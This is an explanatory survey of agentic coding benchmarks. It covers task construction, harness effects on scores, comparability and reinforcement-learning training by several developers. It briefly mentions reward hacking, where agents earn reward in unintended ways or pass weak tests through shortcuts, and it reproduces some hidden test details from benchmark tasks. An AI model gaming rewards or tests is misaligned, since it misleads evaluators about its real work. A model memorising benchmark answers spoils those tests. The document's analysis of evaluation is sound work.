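# Comparing Agentic Coding and Task Benchmark Results Across AI Developers

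## How an agentic benchmark turns a model into a score

When an AI developer releases a new language model, the announcement usually includes a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt, and the score is normally the percentage of tasks solved. In an agentic benchmark, the model works on a computer by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, editing code or clicking through a website. It sees the result of each action and continues until it stops or is interrupted. A model running in this loop is called an agent. Agentic benchmarks now cover software repair, command-line work, customer service and desktop computer use.

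*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments from the US standards institute NIST, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Developers also use benchmark scores in their own safety decisions.

### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair, became a standard part of model announcements. It is built from material on GitHub, a site where open-source projects keep their code. A user who finds a bug files a short written report called an issue. A programmer answers with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. A careful pull request contains both the fix and new tests, small programs that check whether the fix works.

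To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. SymPy's function `kernS` converts a formula typed as text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that `kernS` crashed on the formula `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable named `kern` before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a good task because the report is short and it is clear what a fix has to achieve. The agent receives the text of the report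 and the SymPy code as it stood before the fix.

The code sits in an environment, which is the container, virtual machine or simulated service where the agent acts. For each task, SWE-bench's maintainers build a separate Docker container, an isolated system with the project already installed. In the setup that the research group Epoch AI describes on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*, the container has no network access, and the evaluators delete all project history from after the issue because it contains the human fix.

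A language model only produces text, so it needs software to connect it to the container. This software, called a harness or scaffold, sends the model its prompt, turns its output into commands, returns the results and controls when the run ends. In January 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a deliberately simple harness with a prompt, one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. The run continued until the model signaled that it was finished or filled its context, the 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of text it could take in.

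Anthropic describes a run on another SWE-bench task in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked through the repository, then wrote and ran a small script that reproduced the reported bug. It changed the source code, ran the script again and submitted after 12 steps. For the SymPy bug, the equivalent script would call `kernS` on the reported formula. Some runs took more than 100 turns. The full record of one attempt, with every model output, tool call and result, is called its trajectory.

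After the agent finishes, the verifier, which determines whether the task was done, runs the tests from the original pull request on the agent's code. The agent has not seen these tests. For the SymPy task, the new test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns `2*x/(x-1)`. This is a fail-to-pass test, meaning that it failed on the old code and has to pass on the new. The verifier also runs regression tests, which passed before and have to keep passing, so that an agent cannot fix one function by breaking another. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 regression tests per task. A single failure in either set means the task counts as unsolved. Agents quite often submit code that passes their own checks but fails the hidden tests.

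The fix in the original pull request is the reference solution, or gold patch. On average it changes about 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000, so finding the right place is a large part of the job. The verifier runs tests on the agent's code rather than comparing it with the reference solution line by line, because different code can behave the same way. For example, one task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break, and suggested changing the symbols at both ends of the pattern that checks them. The merged fix, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), changes only the symbol at the end, because changing the one at the start made no difference. An agent that followed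 Grosse's suggestion exactly would write different code with the same behaviour. However, the tests come from the same pull request as the reference solution and can depend on its arbitrary details. OpenAI's reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks they audited.

To get a score, the evaluator runs the agent on every task and takes the percentage solved. That percentage estimates pass@1, the expected share of tasks solved in a single attempt. If p₁ is the chance that the agent solves the first task in one attempt, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on through n tasks, then

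pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The score is an estimate because the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, has 500 tasks that human reviewers screened, so each task is worth 0.2 percentage points in a single run.

### How this differs from a multiple-choice test

GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of 198 difficult science questions. The model gets a question and four possible answers, and a short script extracts the chosen letter from its reply. Little else can vary, so a GPQA score depends almost entirely on the model. Epoch AI found that several widely used implementations each had their own prompt wording and settings, but when it tried different ones on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions. In a separate comparison, Epoch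 AI found that most developers' self-reported GPQA scores were close to its own measurements.

SWE-bench was originally closer to this than it is now. In the 2023 experiments, a search algorithm picked some files, and the model read them with the issue and wrote its fix in a single response. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Later harnesses let a model explore and try things out, and scores rose. OpenAI notes that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, with an early retrieval harness and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR.

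Neither figure is GPT-4's "real" score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why in terms of control theory. At each step, the model receives only the part of the computer's state that the harness puts into its context, along with whatever the harness passes on from earlier steps. If a command fails, the harness determines whether the model receives the error message. An agent that misreads its situation at step five also carries the mistake into every later step, which cannot happen in a single-step task.

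The container an agent runs in can also affect its score, because too little memory can kill a run that was about to succeed. In a multiple-choice test, the computer that records an answer doesn't affect whether it is right. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, concludes that agents with different resource budgets and time limits are not taking the same test.

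Other agentic benchmarks are built the same way. A task in Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, is a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark reports a result for each pairing of model and harness because the harness can make a large difference. NAAIMES (2026), an international evaluation network, excluded agentic evaluations from its best-practice document, saying that harness design and the configuration of the test environment raise further questions of method.

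### When two scores are comparable

Zhang and colleagues write a benchmark score as a function of two things, the model and the harness. Spelling out the other parts of the anatomy gives a longer list:

score = f(model, harness, task version, environment, budget, verifier)

The task version covers which tasks the evaluator ran and in what edition. The budget covers tokens, time, money and the setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. Now take two models, M₁ and M₂, with published scores from two setups, and let c₁ and c₂ stand for everything in each setup other than the model. The gap between the scores splits exactly in two:

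f(M₁, c₁) − f(M₂, c₂) = [f(M₁, c₁) − f(M₂, c₁)] + [f(M₂, c₁) − f(M₂, c₂)]

The first bracket is the gap between the models under the same conditions, and the second is the effect of the change in conditions on M₂ alone. A results table shows only their sum. Two scores can therefore be used to compare the models when all other conditions match, which makes the second bracket zero, or when the effect of each difference in conditions is known and small compared with the gap.

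Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. It calculated that dropping them would change a public leaderboard result for GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible difference is 3.2 points, for a model that solved all of the 484 and none of the 16. The missing tasks therefore cannot account for a ten-point gap between a model scored on 484 tasks and one scored on 500. To rule them out as the cause of a two-point gap, the reader has to assume that the 16 are not unusually hard, which seems reasonable because 11 of them had been solved in at least one earlier public run.

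Two scores may not be comparable even when the tasks and the name of the harness are the same. SWE-bench's maintainers run a leaderboard on which every model uses the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent. They warn that results from mini-SWE-agent's 1.x and 2.x releases are not necessarily comparable, because the older release extracts commands from the model's text, while the newer one has the model call tools through a dedicated interface. A gap between a 1.x score and a 2.x score could therefore come partly from the harness. Any input that a developer does not report has to count as a difference of unknown size.

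Even with perfect matching, the first bracket still depends on c₁. A harness that forces an agent to check its own work will help a model that tends to declare success too early more than it helps a cautious one, and a different harness could narrow or reverse the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues accept two designs as valid. One uses a single named harness for every model and yields a ranking that holds for that harness. The other runs several models through several harnesses and reports how much the ranking changes.

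### Which question the score should answer

Someone reading a table of scores may want to know which model is stronger, which product works better, or how much a model can do at its best. These questions need different tests, so a score that suits one question can answer another poorly.

Comparing models requires a standard harness, meaning one that the evaluator uses unchanged for all of them. On SWE-bench, this is mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a plain command shell and little else, and which its maintainers do not tune to raise scores. Claude Code and Codex are native harnesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Customers benefit if a native harness gets more out of its model, so a fair comparison of coding products runs each as its customers would. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating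 the harness and the model together.

Current benchmarks rank products, meaning fixed pairs of model and harness, much more reliably than they rank models alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 agent runs from 22 benchmarks and estimated a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. The coefficient runs from 0 (all noise) to 1. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for the fixed pairs. For models alone, it was between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark.

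Longer benchmarks would not close that gap. With an unlimited supply of similar tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark rises only to

σ²(models) / (σ²(models) + σ²(fit) / number of harnesses)

where σ²(models) is the variance between models and σ²(fit) is the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better than others. More tasks leave the second term untouched; more harnesses shrink it. Hardy and colleagues put the most that extra tasks could add at 0.097. Their figures for individual benchmarks are rough, since the nine that supplied nearly all the runs used only two or three harnesses each, but that scarcity is itself part of the problem they describe.

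Zhang and colleagues hold that an agentic score is well defined only as a property of the deployed agent. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing two entries of the form "Model M, 65%" means comparing two systems. This is true of entries that name no harness. But a ranking under a named, fixed harness does support a conclusion about the models, though a narrower one than most tables suggest.

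To find out how much a model can do at its best, an evaluator tries several harnesses, adapts them to the model, allows a generous budget and keeps the best result. If the passes are genuine, that result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better harness may exist. Epoch AI warns that tailoring a harness to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark and makes models hard to compare. It therefore recommends a standard harness for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the frontier of what AI can do.

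Safety decisions depend mostly on this last question. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks. It cited GPT-4's range of scores, from 2.7% to 28.3%, as a reason to consider what outsiders might add to a model and to repeat evaluations as often as needed. OpenAI has since stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, but in February 2026 it still described tracking and forecasting autonomous software engineering as an important part of the framework. A weak harness that lowers a model's score by ten points matters less in a product comparison than in a risk assessment, where it can leave the model below a threshold that it would cross if someone else ran it with a better harness.

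## How models are trained by reinforcement learning for long tasks, and what developers disclose

Developers now train models on tasks that closely resemble those in agentic benchmarks, often inside a harness. The main method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actions in better attempts more likely. This can raise benchmark scores substantially. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the score of a small, four-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 65.0%.

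Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's training. The model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, then usually learns to imitate example trajectories, which is called supervised fine-tuning. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the model can already use tools and solve some tasks. This is necessary because the method compares successful attempts with failed ones.

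### The training loop

Developers begin by building tasks in bulk. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), did this. Z.ai collected issues and pull requests from GitHub and filtered them with fixed rules and language models to keep the genuine problem reports. An automated system worked out how to install each project and run its tests, and a language model wrote code to read the results. The system used those results to identify each task's fail-to-pass and regression tests. The process produced more than 10,000 environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. The method is much the same as SWE-bench's, so Z.ai trained GLM-5 on tasks of the same form as the benchmark's.

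Z.ai also generated thousands of command-line tasks. A language model proposed tasks based on real examples, and an agent turned each proposal into a working task with the same parts as a Terminal-Bench task. Another agent then revised each task so that the environment would build reliably, the tests would match the instruction, and no shortcut would pass the tests.

The model attempts each task several times. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used batches of 64 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts per batch. Training papers usually call the trajectory of an attempt a rollout. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

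Many developers then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. The outcome of this comparison is the attempt's advantage. For a group of G attempts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose the model tries a task eight times and passes twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The rarer outcome carries more weight. If the model had passed seven times out of eight, each pass would get only +0.38 and the lone failure −2.65.

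The algorithm then makes the tokens from the two passes more likely and the tokens from the six failures less likely. It counts only tokens that the model generated, not file contents, error messages or other text from the environment. It also limits how much one update can change the model. In GLM-5's training on mathematics, science and other reasoning, a token in a successful attempt stopped contributing to the update once its probability had reached 1.28 times the old value, and a token in a failed attempt stopped contributing once its probability had fallen to 0.8 times the old value.

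If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update, however much computing the attempts used. If the model passes a task with probability p, a group of eight includes both passes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is about 90% for a task the model solves a quarter of the time, but under 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. Developers therefore look for tasks of medium difficulty. NVIDIA measured how hard each task was for the model it was about to train. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, kept only the 183 tasks on which their recorded attempts included both passes and failures. So a developer's count of training environments doesn't show how many of them the model learned from.

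Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences when rewards measure more than passing. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but one earns 0.99 instead of 1 because it was slightly too long. The mean is 0.99875 and the standard deviation is about 0.0033, so the long attempt gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed while the other seven passed. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says it leaves out the division for this reason. Z.ai also subtracts only the mean when it trains GLM-5 on agentic tasks. In the earlier example of two passes out of eight, that would give each pass an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25.

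### What long tasks add

An agent may take hundreds of actions before the verifier runs. In *T1* (2026), a training method for command-line agents, only the last token of a trajectory carries a reward. Basic GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token. If an agent spends 100 turns editing the wrong file before it finds the bug and passes, training makes the wasted turns more likely along with the useful ones. If it diagnoses the bug correctly but then spoils the fix with one bad edit, training makes the correct diagnosis less likely. These errors partly cancel over many attempts, because useful actions appear more often in passes than in failures. But a single reward gives less information about each action as attempts get longer. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

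One remedy is to make finer comparisons. Le and colleagues describe GiGPO, a method that groups actions that agents took from the same state of the environment and estimates an advantage for each step. Another remedy is to reward partial progress. Tasks can be so long that no attempt in a group finishes, which leaves every advantage at zero. *Tev* (2026) adds progress rewards so that a model can learn from such tasks. It is hard to choose measures of progress that an agent can't raise without getting closer to finishing.

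Developers also reward qualities that tests don't check. Cursor scores coding style and communication, and it penalises poor tool use, such as writing a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. During training, its model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and at times used no tool except the terminal. Cursor watches for habits like these and occasionally adds rewards to correct them. For writing and question answering, Z.ai combines fixed rules with two kinds of scoring model. One kind, a language model that writes out its evaluation, is harder to exploit than the other but gives less consistent scores.

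Cursor's reward also includes a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1−q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, the penalty rises by 2 units when x goes from 0 to 3, and by the same amount when x goes from 8 to 15. Extra work therefore adds more to the penalty on a task that needs only a few steps than on one that is already long. Cursor found that the penalty led its model to make several tool calls at once. A benchmark that counts only passes does not measure this efficiency.

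Some rewards are wrong because a container crashes during a good attempt, or because the agent earns the reward in a way the task's designers did not intend, which is known as reward hacking. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training inside existing coding harnesses, treats both as sources of corrupted rewards. Z.ai records why each attempt failed and discards those that failed because of the environment. If more than half of a group of attempts remains, it repeats valid attempts to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it drops the whole group. Stricter tests also help. In *Arctic-SWE*, strengthening the tests lowered the model's scores on its training tasks but improved its results on tasks it had not seen. A steeper training curve can therefore be a result of weaker tests.

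Attempts also differ greatly in length, and NVIDIA allowed up to two hours for each. If every processor had to wait for the slowest of 1,024 attempts, most would be idle for much of that time. Developers therefore train asynchronously, with some processors generating attempts while others update the weights. But a long attempt may start under one version of the model and finish after several updates, so its actions no longer reflect what the current model would do. Z.ai discards an attempt if the oldest model version used in it has fallen too far behind. Cursor sends new weights to the processors during an attempt, so that later actions come from a more recent version. Because long attempts are more likely to fall too far behind, a rule like Z.ai's probably discards a larger share of them than of short ones.

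A long attempt can also exceed the model's context window. In *Li²SAO* (2026), the agent could take up to 300 turns in an hour, and the harness compressed the history to keep it within about 128,000 tokens. Cursor has the model write its own summaries and continue from them. The final reward applies to both the summaries and the actions, so training favours summaries that preserve what the agent later needs. In Cursor's experiments, this produced fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than compressing the history with a separate prompt. However, part of what the model learns this way is useful only in a harness that lets it summarise its own work.

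### What developers disclose

Several developers of open-weight models, as well as Cursor, have published accounts of their agentic training, though they measure different things. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes training across general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks. According to an outside commentary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, and then trained a single model to reproduce their behaviour, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek also trained specialist models for V4 and merged them by distillation. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* describes the platform that ran their practice environments. Poolside, which also develops coding models, published its account in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical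 Report* (2026).

| Account | Tasks and environments | Training setup |
|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | Over 10,000 software environments from GitHub, thousands of generated terminal tasks, and search questions built from web pages | Reward minus group mean; more than 1,000 attempts running at once |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | A large set of coding tasks modelled on common uses of Cursor, with a breakdown by category | Cursor's product harness; rewards for solution quality, behaviour and brevity; learning curves |
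| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Executable terminal, software and search tasks | GRPO; 64 tasks with 16 attempts each; two-hour limit |
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* | Code repositories, terminal sandboxes and mathematics with tools | Poolside's product harness, after supervised training that included other harnesses |
| *Kimi K3* | General, agentic and coding tasks | Several effort levels; contexts of up to a million tokens |
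| DeepSeek V4 | Real tool environments | GRPO for each specialist, then distillation; hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once on one cluster |

Moonshot's and Z.ai's counts can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for Kimi K3, according to the commentary. These are isolated systems started during training and evaluation, and one task can use many of them. Z.ai's 10,000 environments are distinct tasks. Neither count measures how much computing went into training. *Li²SAO*, by contrast, reports 200 training steps on 64 Nvidia A800 processors.

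Cursor reports that both average performance and the best result from repeated attempts improved steadily during reinforcement learning, on a held-out set that included tasks from CursorBench, its internal benchmark. This suggests that its model became able to solve tasks it had not solved before, at least within the number of attempts Cursor tried. Some researchers argue instead that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already reach. If so, pass@1 should rise while pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, barely moves.

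Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which it trained further on a large collection of code before applying reinforcement learning. The improvement from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 therefore reflects both kinds of training. In a smaller experiment with a Qwen model, Cursor found that versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards after an identical run of reinforcement learning. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way, according to the deeplearning.ai article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, which lists the additional training data as undisclosed.

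Checking training data for overlap with a benchmark only partly shows how well training has prepared a model for it. Cursor says CursorBench tasks come from its own engineers' coding sessions, which keeps them out of public training data. For a benchmark built from public code, a developer can search the training set and remove matching tasks. But GLM-5 was also trained on about 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests before its reinforcement learning began, and removing exact matches would still leave many examples of the kind of work SWE-bench tests.

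### Training in the product's own harness

Cursor trains its model with nearly the same tools as its product uses, and runs a copy of the product's servers to do so. During training, it sometimes removes tools or applies stricter checks to the model's tool calls. Poolside also runs reinforcement learning in the harness it ships to customers.

There is a strong case for this if the question is which product works better, because a model that has learned to use the product's tools well is more useful to customers. Cursor also argues that public benchmarks are a poor guide to its customers' work. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. CursorBench's task descriptions are also shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the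 public benchmarks. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%.

That 25.3-point gain shows that Cursor's training worked for Cursor's tasks and tools, though outsiders can't rerun the private benchmark to check it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% in Cursor's harness, so a model can perform well there without Cursor's training.

It is much harder to say how far Composer 2 improved on Kimi K2.5 as a model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness, a gain of 8.6 points. But Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in its own setup, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points. Cursor describes the two models' performance on this benchmark as similar. The training may have made the model better at repairing software, or it may mostly have taught the model to use Cursor's tools as well as Kimi K2.5 could already use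 Moonshot's. Running Composer 2 in Moonshot's setup would help to separate these explanations, but Cursor reports its own models' scores only in its own harness. The improvement is clearer on Terminal-Bench, where Composer 2 gained 14.4 points in the same harness and 10.9 points against Moonshot's own figure.

### How much carries over to other harnesses and tasks

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, argues that a model trained in one harness often learns to solve tasks under that harness's conventions. For example, it may come to depend on the order in which the harness presents earlier messages, and do worse when another harness uses a different order.

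Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this directly. They divided a harness into five parts: the standing instructions, the tools, the way results appear, the handling of context and the required workflow. With three versions of each part, they could assemble 243 harnesses. They trained one copy of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters in a single base harness and another across 18 harnesses. Then they tested both copies in the base harness, in 18 combinations that neither had used in training, and in Claude Code, which was also new to both. These are the percentages of tasks solved on ClawGym-Bench, a test of general office and file work:

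| Training | Base harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.82 | 48.12 | 46.02 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.63 | 58.60 | 49.62 |

The model trained in one harness lost 11.7 points when it moved to the unseen combinations. Most of the drop came from unfamiliarity rather than from those harnesses being harder to use, since the model trained across 18 harnesses lost only about one point in the same move. Much of the single-harness training still carried over, raising the model's score by about 13 points from 34.80% in the unseen combinations and by about 8 points from 37.56% in Claude Code.

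The gain could disappear when both the harness and the type of task changed. On PinchBench, which covers research, scheduling and other everyday work, the model trained in one harness scored 50.25% in Claude Code, slightly below its original score of 51.48%. The model trained across 18 harnesses reached 59.78%. But on JobBench-Easy, a test of professional work, single-harness training raised the score in Claude Code from 7.04% to 10.05%.

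*OpenForgeRL* (2026) found a similar pattern with three complete harnesses. Supervised and reinforcement learning in one of them, ZeroClaw, raised a model's score there by 13.5 points, from 32.5% to 46.0%, but raised it by only 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 points in Codex. The model had started much lower in those two harnesses, and its relative improvement in Codex, from 12.2% to 16.8%, was 38%, close to the 42% in ZeroClaw. Training in all three harnesses, however, raised the Codex score to 32.5%, so most of the improvement in Codex came only when the training included it.

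Training a model in several harnesses does not guarantee a gain. Le and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 model on recorded attempts from four harnesses. Its average score on SWE-bench Verified in those harnesses rose by 0.48 or 0.77 points, depending on how they grouped the rewards. In a fifth harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Because the model improved so little in the familiar harnesses, the experiment was a weak test of whether gains transfer to new ones. The model also solved only about 6% of the tasks and learned from a fixed set of recordings, so the result is weak evidence about large training runs in which the model keeps making new attempts.

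A developer can also train the harness along with the model. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a system that revises written guidance, tools and automatic checks while the model learns. After the researchers removed the guidance, its benefit remained, which suggests that the model had absorbed it. But the agent still performed best with the revised tools and checks. A score for the full agent would therefore overstate how well the model would do without them.

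These findings complicate comparisons even when every model runs in the same harness. Kuaishou used mini-SWE-agent, the standard harness on SWE-bench's leaderboard, in its reinforcement learning for KAT-Coder-V2.5. Poolside used recorded mini-SWE-agent attempts in supervised training. A model that has practised in mini-SWE-agent may score higher on the leaderboard than an equally capable model that has only used its developer's own tools. The size of this advantage among leading models is unknown, since these transfer experiments used models with at most about 30 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and Moonshot also varied the harness during its training, as Le and colleagues note. An evaluator could reduce the problem by testing each model in several harnesses, including at least one that developers are unlikely to have used in training.

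Training can favour a particular type of task in the same way. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes 10,159 environments in which an agent builds a complete software project from a written specification. After training on them, a Qwen model gained 22.6 points on NL2Repo-Bench, which tests the same kind of work. Its average gain across five benchmarks of long coding and agentic tasks was 8.5 points. If NL2Repo-Bench was one of the five, the other four rose by about five points on average, less than a quarter of the NL2Repo-Bench gain. A reader who saw only the NL2Repo-Bench result would therefore overestimate how much the training improved the model's other work.

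## What the main benchmarks test, and how their versions differ

Training that helps a model with one kind of task can help much less with another, so readers need to know what each benchmark contains. The benchmarks developers reported in late 2026 also differ in how long the tasks take, what the agent can access, how the verifier grades the result, and whether outsiders can see the tasks.

### Repairing existing software

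SWE-bench Verified remains the best-known benchmark of software repair. Its issues, fixes and tests are all public on GitHub. SWE-bench Multilingual applies the same format to 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and SWE-bench Multimodal adds screenshots and design mockups to the issue reports.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, built the harder SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic describes it in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the report released with those models. Pro's tasks come from actively maintained projects and require larger fixes that span several files, and fewer of their answers are public. Scale publishes 731 of the 1,865 tasks and keeps the other 1,134 private, including some from commercial startups' code.

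DeepSWE is smaller, with 113 tasks in version 1.1, according to Vellum, a software company that writes about model releases. Several of the leading models have nearly the same score on it. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 72.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores amounts to less than two tasks.

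The ten tasks in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) come from private codebases that the company licensed from other businesses. In one task, an invoicing service has started sending every bill without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are exempt whichever business they buy from. The agent gets these rules in its instructions but has to work out where and how to apply them in the company's code. It can call test copies of the tax service and a ledger.

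This is closer to an engineer's ordinary work than fixing a well-described bug in a public library, but ten tasks are a small sample. Specific Labs ran each model eight times per task in a product harness such as Claude Code or Codex, for a total of 80 attempts per model. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 31 passes (38.8%), and GPT-6 Astra came second with 27.

### Working in a terminal

Terminal-Bench tests programming, setting up systems and recovering when something goes wrong, all through a command line. Version 4.0 has 66 public tasks and gives the agent up to eight hours for each. Outside contributors propose and repair tasks, and anyone can follow the discussion. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, notes in *Terminal-Bench 4.0* that the public site marks its data with a canary string. Developers can search for this distinctive piece of text to keep the tasks out of their training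 data.

Researchers at Stanford University lead a companion benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, whose 70 tasks come from scientists' own work. The tasks include analysing data, running simulations, reconstructing images and proving theorems. The agent must produce output that a test can check, such as a working simulation, a data file or a proof. The organisers received 920 proposals and approved 464, from which contributors built 386 candidate tasks.

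Reviewers wanted tasks that the leading systems could not already solve easily, which partly explains the low scores at launch. Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0%. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, reached 64.6% in OpenAI's table. An increase that large shows real progress on these tasks, but Opus 5's score is weak evidence of how much of a scientist's ordinary work it could do.

### Building whole programs

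In SWE-bench, the agent changes a few lines of a program that already works. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, the agent receives a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line utilities to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent gets a command shell, 1,000 steps and six hours, with no internet access.

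The documentation does not describe everything the original program does, so the agent has to experiment. It might give the program an unusual input, record the output, revise its own version and compare the two. Four leading agents used between 23% and 34% of their actions on these experiments. Another agent, which could see the source code, had written the hidden tests beforehand. Each test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy.

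The benchmark has more than 248,000 tests, or about 1,240 per program. Vetto explains that a task counts as resolved only if every test passes. A reconstruction that gets 99% of the behaviour right therefore scores 0, though it would score 0.99 if the evaluator reported the average share of tests passed. Anthropic reports the average share. Mythos 5 passed between 84% and 93% of the tests, depending on how many episodes of up to a million tokens it had, but this range cannot be compared with a percentage of programs fully rebuilt.

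Some projects are too large to grade as pass or fail. FrontierSWE gives agents 20 hours for each of 17 projects, such as building a server that behaves like the PostgreSQL database but stores its data in SQLite. The verifier measures how fast the result runs or how many functions work. Anthropic reports scores of 2.12 for Fable 5, 3.26 for Opus 4.8 and 3.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Lower is better, and the scores appear to be average rankings. If so, adding or removing a competitor could change a model's score even if its work stayed the same.

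### Operating a computer and using office tools

In OSWorld, the agent uses mouse and keyboard actions on an Ubuntu desktop to edit documents, browse the web and manage files. The original benchmark has 369 tasks. Anthropic runs 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition, with a limit of 100 actions each. Mythos 5 scored 85.0% and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored 85.4%, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish strong models. Its successor, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 longer workflows and allows up to 500 steps.

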